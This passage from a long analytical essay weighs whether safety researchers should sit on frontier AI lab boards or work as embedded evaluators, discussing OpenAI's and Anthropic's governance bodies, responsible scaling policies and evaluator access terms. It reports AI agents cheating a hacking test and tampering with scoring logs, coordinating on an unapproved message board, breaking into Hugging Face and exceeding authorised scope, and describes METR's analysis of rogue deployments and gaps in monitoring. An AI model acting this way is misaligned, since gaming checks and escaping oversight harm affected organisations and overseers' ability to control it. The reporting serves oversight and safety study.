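Baron and Hershey also tested whether a bad result damages the decision-maker's reputation. In their fourth experiment, 29 people predicted doctors' future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated doctors about 3 points lower after a bad result, even though other staff had carried out the procedures. In the fifth, 111 students imagined that a classmate had twice chosen which of two decks to draw a card from, and that the student and the classmate would each win $20 if the card was red. They then decided whether to let the classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The rest did not change their minds.

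The harshest critics of the OpenAI grant say that everyone who recommended it should be kept away from decisions about AI safety, but losing the boardroom fight in 2023 is weak evidence about who had good judgement in 2017.

### Defensive decisions

People who expect others to judge them by results have a reason to make defensive decisions, in which they choose an option they think is worse because it is easier to defend if things go badly. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17% reported that half or more were defensive.

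The managers' examples were mostly mundane. One manager was fairly sure a senior colleague would seriously harm the team, but kept him on to avoid a conflict. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Another gave a job to an internal candidate under pressure from superiors, despite believing an outsider would do it better. Avoiding conflict accounted for 35% of the examples and pressure from superiors for 19%. Few managers worried about being sued.

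Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to mistakes by looking for causes rather than culprits. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), and both measures came from the same questionnaire, so it cannot show that blame caused the defensive decisions. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions became more common when people did not feel safe taking risks in front of their team and their leader also seemed inauthentic, but an authentic leader could make up for the lack of safety in the team.

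A foundation deciding whether to accept a seat on a lab's board is in a similar position to these managers. The benefits would go to the public and be hard to trace to anyone, but if the lab caused a disaster, news coverage would name the foundation. Funders quite plausibly refuse for this reason sometimes, but nobody seems to have asked them the question that the German managers answered. That funders don't mention fear of blame tells us little, because the managers rarely mentioned fear even when asked. Only eleven per cent gave it as a cause of defensive decisions, mostly in their colleagues, and none of their examples was about somebody being too afraid.

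Defensive decisions can also lead people to take risks. Artinger and colleagues give the example of a manager who buys an investment he believes is overvalued because everyone else is buying it. If he loses money, so will his rivals, and nobody will single him out. A young researcher whose friends nearly all work at Anthropic could make the same kind of decision by taking a job there despite her doubts. Before 2023, joining a lab was probably the easier choice to defend in much of the safety community, so fear of blame may have pushed people into the labs then and out of them later.

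Omission bias discourages engagement more consistently. It is the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. A parent shows it by refusing a vaccine with a small risk even though the disease it prevents is more dangerous. A safety researcher who joins a lab and helps build something harmful has done harm by acting. If she stays away and the lab misses a fault she would have caught, hardly anyone will consider her responsible.

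Baron and Hershey's third experiment included something close to a test of omission bias, although they did not test the bias itself. Forty people rated other people's choices between gambles on a scale from 30 to −30, always knowing what the rejected option would have paid. Ratings were 9.9 points higher on average when the chosen gamble turned out well than when it turned out badly. When the person had rejected the riskier gamble, ratings were only 5.0 points higher if that gamble would have lost than if it would have won. So raters gave about half as much weight to the rejected gamble's results, even though they knew those results, which people outside a laboratory rarely do.

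### A worked example

Suppose a lab offers a safety organisation a close partnership. To use invented numbers, the organisation thinks the partnership has a 30% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 20% chance of doing 8 units of visible harm, and a 50% chance of making no difference. Its director might give the visible harm three times as much weight because she expects to be blamed for it.

| Result | Chance | Value | Contribution to the total | Contribution with visible harm tripled |
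|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 30% | +10 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Visible harm | 20% | −8 | −1.6 | −4.8 |
| No effect | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +1.4 | −1.8 |

The partnership is worth accepting at +1.4, but she turns it down because tripling the weight on harm brings her total to −1.8. Any weight above about 1.9 makes the total negative. If ten organisations refuse offers like this one, they give up 14 units of good between them, and no newspaper reports it. If all ten accept and their results are independent, there is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one partnership ends in visible harm, giving critics an example to cite for years.

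Some of the extra weight can be legitimate. A safety organisation that people stop trusting may lose donors, staff and the attention of governments, all of which it needs for its other work. That damage belongs in the 8 units of harm, but it is a mistake to count the director's own embarrassment as harm to the world.

The director could easily refuse without thinking about blame at all. If she read about OpenAI's exit agreements and its skipped safety reviews and now believes that the chance of harm is 40%, the partnership is worth 3.0 − 3.2, or −0.2, and she should say no. An outsider who sees only that she refused cannot tell which calculation she made. It would help to know whether she would accept if nobody could ever find out, since a director who fears blame would then say yes, while one who thinks the partnership is harmful would still refuse. Most people who objected to the OpenAI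 job listings seem to belong to the second group, since they worried about what newcomers would end up doing inside the company.

### What the OpenAI crisis can fairly teach

Outcome bias may not explain why everyone who turned against the labs after 2023 did so. Participants in the bypass experiment knew that the risk of death was 8%, so they learned nothing about the decision from the patient's death. Nobody had a comparable figure for OpenAI. Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which a result is proper evidence about a decision, and both apply here to some extent.

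When the people judging a decision do not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result makes it somewhat more likely that the decision was careless. This is why governments hold inquiries into disasters and seldom into successes. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding OpenAI in 2017, so outsiders know a good deal about that decision. They know far less about what Karnofsky saw as a director, or what OpenAI's lawyers told the board in November 2023, so it is fair to let the results count a little when judging what the directors did.

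The other arises when similar decisions lie ahead. If a deck has an unknown mix of red and black cards, and every proportion is equally likely, the chance that the first card drawn is red is one half. If that card is black and goes back into the deck, the chance of red on the next draw falls to one third. With an ordinary deck, known to be half red, it would stay at one half. Before November 2023, nobody had seen the nonprofit board of a leading AI lab try to remove its chief executive. That situation was much more like the unknown deck, so a single result justified a substantial change of mind about boards.

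One way to tell a fair lesson from hindsight is to ask whether it would still hold if Altman had stayed out. Toner and McCauley had concluded before they voted that they could not supervise a chief executive who misled them, so that lesson does not depend on the outcome. It had also been clear since 2019 that a funder's influence shrinks as the lab finds richer backers. The staff's threat to leave showed that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when another company will hire everyone, and it would have shown this even if the directors had held out and won.

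Other lessons, such as the claim that safety-minded directors are bound to lose, depend almost entirely on how events turned out. Some accounts of Altman's motives have the same weakness, because they infer a plan from the outcome. One commenter suggested that Altman had given board seats to safety people to win their approval while OpenAI was small, then removed them when he no longer needed it, and pointed out that he had come out ahead. But as someone replied, Altman was a co-chair of the board when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and didn't become chief executive until two years later. Another commenter supposed that he had designed the board to unseat Musk.

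Any judgment of the 2017 grant should also take into account that it was not yet obvious then that AI would advance mainly through ever more computing power. According to one member of the community, many assumed that regulation was hopeless because governments cannot control algorithms, and it came to look feasible only once specialised chips had become the bottleneck. There were fewer alternatives to seeking influence inside a lab in 2017 than there are now, so a funder could reasonably have taken the seat then and could reasonably refuse a similar one today.

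Some critics cannot be accused of hindsight, though their arguments may be wrong for other reasons. Hoffman objected to the OpenAI grant in April 2017, weeks after it began. People were arguing years before the scandals over whether 80,000 Hours should recommend jobs at OpenAI, according to someone who was there. The critic who emailed the organisation in May 2023 did so six months before the board dismissed Altman.

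Early critics of OpenAI deserve more credit than people who changed their minds in 2024, but some caution is still needed. People made many predictions about OpenAI in 2017, and the ones repeated now are mostly those that later events seem to support. The board crisis is also less relevant to Hoffman's argument than his admirers tend to assume. His case against the grant did not depend on whether the board could remove a chief executive, and it would have been just as strong if the directors had won. Someone who accepted his argument because the directors lost may well have reached the right conclusion, but she should check whether she would have found it convincing in 2017.

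## What is lost without board members and close advisers?

The 2023 crisis showed that a board seat gives less power over a popular chief executive than many people had assumed. But board members still have powers that no journalist, campaigner or outside evaluator has, and a safety-minded person who declines a seat gives up those powers.

### What a director can do

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Their directors vote on the chief executive and may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose connected with their role, and a court can order the company to comply. Executives owe legal duties to the company, so lying in response to a director's questions carries legal risk. An outsider who asks the same questions has no right to an answer. Embedded evaluators see some of the same records, but only on terms they have agreed with the lab.

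Anthropic explained in 2023 that boards are ordinarily pushed towards profit because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to weaken that pressure. Each is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against returns to investors, and each has given a separate body power over who sits on the board.

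### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before changing its mission or selling major assets.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups that monitor OpenAI's restructuring, the committee oversees safety practices in both the development and the release of models, has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions, and can demand safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's own directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured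 these terms in 2025.

OpenAI has not published the contract or said what it counts as a safety and security decision, so nobody outside knows how far the right of approval reaches. This matters because a model can do damage long before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were running in internal tests. Christiano also fears that once AI can do all of a lab's research, the following six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A committee that could only stop releases would have no say over most of this internal testing and research.

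The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although the Foundation has been hiring people to give away money. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors OpenAI added in July 2026, both run businesses that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

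These appointments help in estimating what OpenAI would have done if Christiano had refused. The 2025 terms gave it until late October 2026 to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who is only an observer at the company, appears to be that director, so OpenAI would have had to appoint someone else. If it had picked the chief executive of another customer, the committee would have had the same powers but one fewer member able to judge whether a method for monitoring AI agents works. Most of Christiano's counterfactual influence on the board comes from his ability to make that judgment.

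### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trustees are further from daily decisions. The trust holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It cannot block a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to dismiss the chief executive in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. To remove Dario Amodei, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to vote him out, or replace those directors and wait for the new ones to do it.

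Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and management. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company's certificate of incorporation requires it to warn the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Christiano, the only alignment researcher among them, left in 2024. The other four ran the RAND Corporation, two global health and development charities, and an effective altruism organisation. Neil "Buddy" Shah, one of the two charity heads, is now the chair. Later appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

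Anthropic's trustees have elected directors mostly from business. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell served in the Trump White House. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the directors' backgrounds support his view. OpenAI has alarmed the safety community more, yet at least two members of its safety committee are specialists in the field. Narasimhan knows how to bring risky products to market under close regulation, but neither he nor Liddell is likely to spot a badly designed model test. The founders could spot one, but they are the people Narasimhan and Liddell are supposed to supervise.

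There is no sign that safety researchers turned down seats on Anthropic's board, so withdrawal may have had nothing to do with who holds them. The board's membership still gives some idea of who fills such seats when safety researchers do not.

### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through one special share, and public investors cannot outvote them or the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' votes decide the three board seats that the trust does not fill. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic's nominating committee to be independent, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

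Anthropic's founders can lose their control of the company. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three founders remain, for 90 days in a row, in the company that holds their share. After the transition, the share is cancelled without compensation. The trust would then have the most power at Anthropic.

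For now, others can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its designers called it an experiment and wanted a way out if it went wrong. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required majority rising over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected against investors who want faster profits but poorly protected against a chief executive whose staff support him, both of whom OpenAI's directors faced in 2023.

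The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Its appointees became a majority of the board when Narasimhan joined, as Anthropic announced. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. loops points out that Amodei could not break a tie in which he had a conflict of interest, such as a vote on his own job, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway. The trust therefore lacked a board majority, its main source of power, during the summer of 2026, when several labs were discovering that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

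### Did either body act in 2026?

The best public evidence that OpenAI's committee changes anything is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. He did not say which models were delayed or why, so the delays may have allowed OpenAI to fix something dangerous or may only have moved a launch by a week. Even so, this is stronger evidence of influence than anyone has been able to produce for Karnofsky's four and a half years as a director.

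Kolter testified on 12 May, coincidentally the same day that OpenAI's agents began using an unauthorised message board. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what happened next. An OpenAI team noticed the messages in May but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity traced it to a test of the models' hacking abilities and advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack on Hugging Face came the following weekend. OpenAI took another week to realise that its own models were responsible, partly because the systems that monitor models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

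OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, though it has said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. In August, the company paused some training and testing as a model called Astra approached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

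No public account describes the committee taking part in either decision. It may have done nothing, or pressed for both decisions in private. Outsiders learned of the two earlier delays only because Musk sued.

Outsiders can see even less at Anthropic, whose models also got into other organisations' systems. The trust does not have to file anything publicly, so they can't tell whether the trustees questioned management closely about those incidents or never discussed them.

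The Hugging Face attack shows how a committee seat can help, and its limits. In May, a committee member could have asked whether the monitoring systems covered internal tests, and she would have been entitled to an answer. An outsider would have needed a leak even to know the question was worth asking. But the committee already had Kolter, who has spent years studying how machine learning systems fail, and the monitors still did not run. Expertise on a part-time committee only helps if somebody thinks to ask, or if staff know which problems to report.

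### When staff, investors and the chief executive disagree

The usual objection to joining a frontier lab's board is that directors' formal powers fail when they are most needed, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

The money at stake has grown since. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases by the time it listed, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. A director who wants to hold back a major model for six months is asking the company to forgo revenue it needs to pay those bills. Employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, so they also have a great deal to lose from a long delay. Mowshowitz also found a claim in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A director who tried to stop that work would be opposing the plan the company gave its investors.

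Most uses of a seat never lead to a confrontation. A request for another two weeks of tests is easy to grant, and Kolter says that OpenAI granted such requests without resistance. Someone taking a seat today should expect to win small delays and better answers, but should not count on stopping the company when it badly wants to go ahead. These small improvements matter a lot if catastrophe would come from an accumulation of careless steps, and much less if it would come from one decision that the chief executive is determined to make.

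A board member may also hear about a training plan or a near miss months before the public does, while the lab can still change course. Confidentiality stops her from publishing what she learns, but she can raise it with other directors, vote against a proposal, have her objection recorded in the minutes, or resign.

That record can matter later. Toner, McCauley and Zilis gave testimony about Altman that no outside critic could have given. But it came out two and a half years late, and a director's early information is of little use if executives are not telling her the truth, as McCauley came to suspect.

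### How outsiders' advice became the responsible scaling policy

Advisers have no vote, and a lab that takes their advice can present the idea as its own. The history of responsible scaling policies is a better test case than most for what advice can achieve, because it is unusually well documented.

In early 2023 labs said they would be careful with dangerous models, but they had not said what would make them stop. ARC Evals, a small team within Christiano's Alignment Research Center, had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. The team, which later became METR, developed the idea that a lab should decide in advance which protections each dangerous ability would require, and not proceed without them.

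Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for its help. It borrowed the policy's levels from the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require stronger security against theft and barriers against misuse. Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable before those protections were ready. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust.

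Other labs soon adopted similar policies. OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. The idea came from a team of perhaps a few dozen people, and it reached the law in about two years. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act contains similar expectations.

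Some of this would probably have happened without ARC Evals. Anthropic's founders already worried about catastrophic risk, researchers at several labs were working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and governments were beginning to ask for commitments. But the team knew what such tests could and could not detect because labs had let it examine unreleased models. Someone who refused all contact with labs could have published the same proposal, but would have known less about what a lab could carry out, and fewer people inside would have been ready to listen.

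The policy also changed how Anthropic behaved. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the next level of protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That meant tighter security and new filters. Anthropic might have taken similar precautions without a written policy, but the policy had set out which result should trigger them.

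### What survived the February 2026 revision

Anthropic's promise to hold back when it lacked adequate safeguards was the hardest to keep, and it did not last as long as the others. Before 2026, critics had already complained that Anthropic had quietly dropped commitments to plan for a pause and to define the next level's safeguards before training models at the current one. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would now hold back for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised to publish plans for improving its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

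A serious argument for this change is that if a careful lab stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Anthropic made the change when rivals were close behind and a pause would have hurt the company far more. It has not published what the trustees advised, and Christiano, the trustee who knew most about the idea's origins, had left two years earlier. ARC Evals, which had persuaded Anthropic to adopt the pledge, had no vote on removing it.

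OpenAI's commitments weakened in a different way. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking this framework, so it had a reason to promise less in it. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the Preparedness Framework in several respects. It leaves out the commitment to stop development once a model reaches a critical level, and it applies largely to models in use outside the company. OpenAI "may" seek outside views under the new framework, whereas the older one commits it to working with third parties. This comparison comes from critics of OpenAI, but both documents are public.

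The older framework was also incomplete. OpenAI had planned to write the safeguards for critical models before it had such a model, but it classed Astra as critical for hacking without having written them. It has since promised an update. It did pause some of its work as Astra approached the threshold. The framework was not the only reason for the pause, because the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI another reason to be cautious, but without a threshold there would have been no agreed point at which to worry.

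On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This sounds much like the pledge the company had dropped nine months earlier, but Mowshowitz understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Amodei also did not say what test result would trigger a delay or who could insist on one. The 2023 policy had a threshold and could be changed only by a board vote, yet the company still dropped the pledge.

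The testing has lasted better, and frontier labs now routinely check new models for specific dangerous abilities and publish policies on how they will handle them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the policies they publish. The law largely codified what the leading companies already said they were doing, so if ARC Evals had not worked with the labs in 2023, legislators would have had much less to work from two years later.

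## What is lost when outside safety groups stop working with labs?

Labs let several outside groups, including METR (formerly ARC Evals), examine unreleased models. These groups have no vote on a release, but they can publish some of what they find, which directors and employees mostly cannot do. If one of them stops working with a lab, the public loses the findings that group could have published, unless someone else gets access and learns as much.

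### What METR learned inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the fullest account from this kind of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether the AI agents these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March could escape human control.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each also shared unpublished information about what its models could do, how quickly they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR also drew on its own tests of public models, the safety documents companies release with those models, and a separate exercise, proposed by an Anthropic employee, that looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic.

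METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or giving permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

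That warning has proved fairly accurate. By July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were coordinating through a message board that no human had approved. This came close to a rogue deployment, although the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started.

An outsider could have guessed at the agents' abilities by testing public models. Their opportunities were much harder to judge because they depend on how well each company monitors its agents, which only the companies could tell METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the group's work as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date. The claim is plausible, partly because few comparable assessments exist.

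METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its unpublished facts could be made public. METR then wrote the public report. Some earlier agreements had required a lab's approval before METR could publish, but this time the companies could only comment on a draft they saw a week before publication.

METR openly described the concessions it had made. A company could leave partway through without public disclosure if it had not yet approved any of its information for publication. Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were lost this way. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could neither firmly defend nor tie closely to its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between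 the companies, because its work depends on their goodwill.

The main conclusions can still hold despite all this, because they concern the four companies as a group. But readers can't tell from the report which of the four monitors its agents most carefully, which a regulator or job applicant would want to know. The right to leave quietly is a bigger problem, because the company with the most alarming records has the strongest reason to drop out. A report on the companies that stay could therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

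One reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May, but it was less true by August, when OpenAI badly needed someone credible to explain what its agents had done.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders onto its premises for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned.

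Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat that worked across their whole hacking test, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, and tried to tamper with its logs. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong noticed, with some admiration, that at least one agent refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious.

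Hugging Face could see the break-in on its own servers, but not what the agents had written to one another or how they had reasoned about the test, because those records belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report, but without the outsiders, the public would have had an account of the incident only from the company that caused it.

Working with OpenAI also let the outside researchers get more complete data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the researchers came back twice. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data, Reuters reported. Someone outside the company who read only OpenAI's account could not have noticed those gaps.

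Even so, six days was short for the task. If all three researchers were on site every day, they had 18 working days between them to cover about 1,200 agents, or roughly 67 agents per person per day. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. In an X post quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The broad story is probably right, since so many agents left records of it, but the finer claims about why the agents behaved as they did are less certain.

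OpenAI removed some non-public information from the report, and Wijk and colleagues said that none of it was important to their conclusions except where noted. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said some of their choices reflected a worry that a harsher report would deter labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The worry is reasonable, but it probably made the report a little gentler than one by investigators with a legal right of access.

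A LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for this rather than the researchers. He thought the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. He wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not agree to it.

METR has since asked labs to do something similar voluntarily. It wants them to track such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had collected 44 cases in which large developers' agents acted against users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results.

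Such facts can also come out through lawsuits, without an invitation from the lab. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit comes late, while the METR and Redwood report came out about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI will also contest the attorney general's claim.

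### From the September pledges to signed terms

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy that a lab is about to release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that they could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model cannot reveal this. In addition, models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

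Apollo Research's staff had learned some of this through earlier work with OpenAI. Together they tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme (work covertly against their developers). They also found that during one stage of training, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to want over what users or OpenAI's leaders had asked for. Apollo could hardly have shown this without copies of a model from different points in its training, which labs do not release.

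On 12 September 2026, in an essay calling on companies to slow down, Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic. He thought they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and days later the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but gave no details of how to carry it out.

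The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

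Some of these fears are well founded, because someone who has seen how a lab trains its best model knows something competitors would pay a great deal for. But the details a lab most wants to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, the way a lab rewards a model during training is valuable to competitors and also helps explain why the model cheats.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' sources had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, although it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators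 seemed to have progressed, and a week later METR's staff began to receive their access at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by trial and reward.

| Group | What it examines | Length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports, subject to redactions |
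| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A first phase, length unstated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Its own report, subject to redactions and without results on internal-only models |
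| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI find and fix faults | Length unstated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work goes on |

METR's pilot may be the most useful of the four to outsiders, because models seem to learn much of their bad behaviour in training runs of this kind. METR chooses what to look for within the agreed run. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, though, and OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the pilot was a smaller project. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents. The two have provisionally agreed on a second, wider study of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

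Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report.

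Transluce can publish results only on models that OpenAI has already released, so the public will learn less than the committee Christiano sits on. That committee is part-time and has no known staff of its own, so an expert review of the tests it relies on could help it a great deal. If Transluce withdrew, the committee would lose as much as the public. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

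As a check on OpenAI, Goodfire's pilot would be the smallest loss, because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to audit a company that might buy it.

None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mowshowitz considers such checks an evaluator's main job, and their omission is strange given OpenAI's record in 2026.

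### What assessors may see and say

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how an assessor can work inside a lab and still depend on it. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

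Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the same thing independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an employee mentions that the monitors were off during some of last month's tests. If the relevant logs are outside the scope of the pilot, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may never learn what the employee said.

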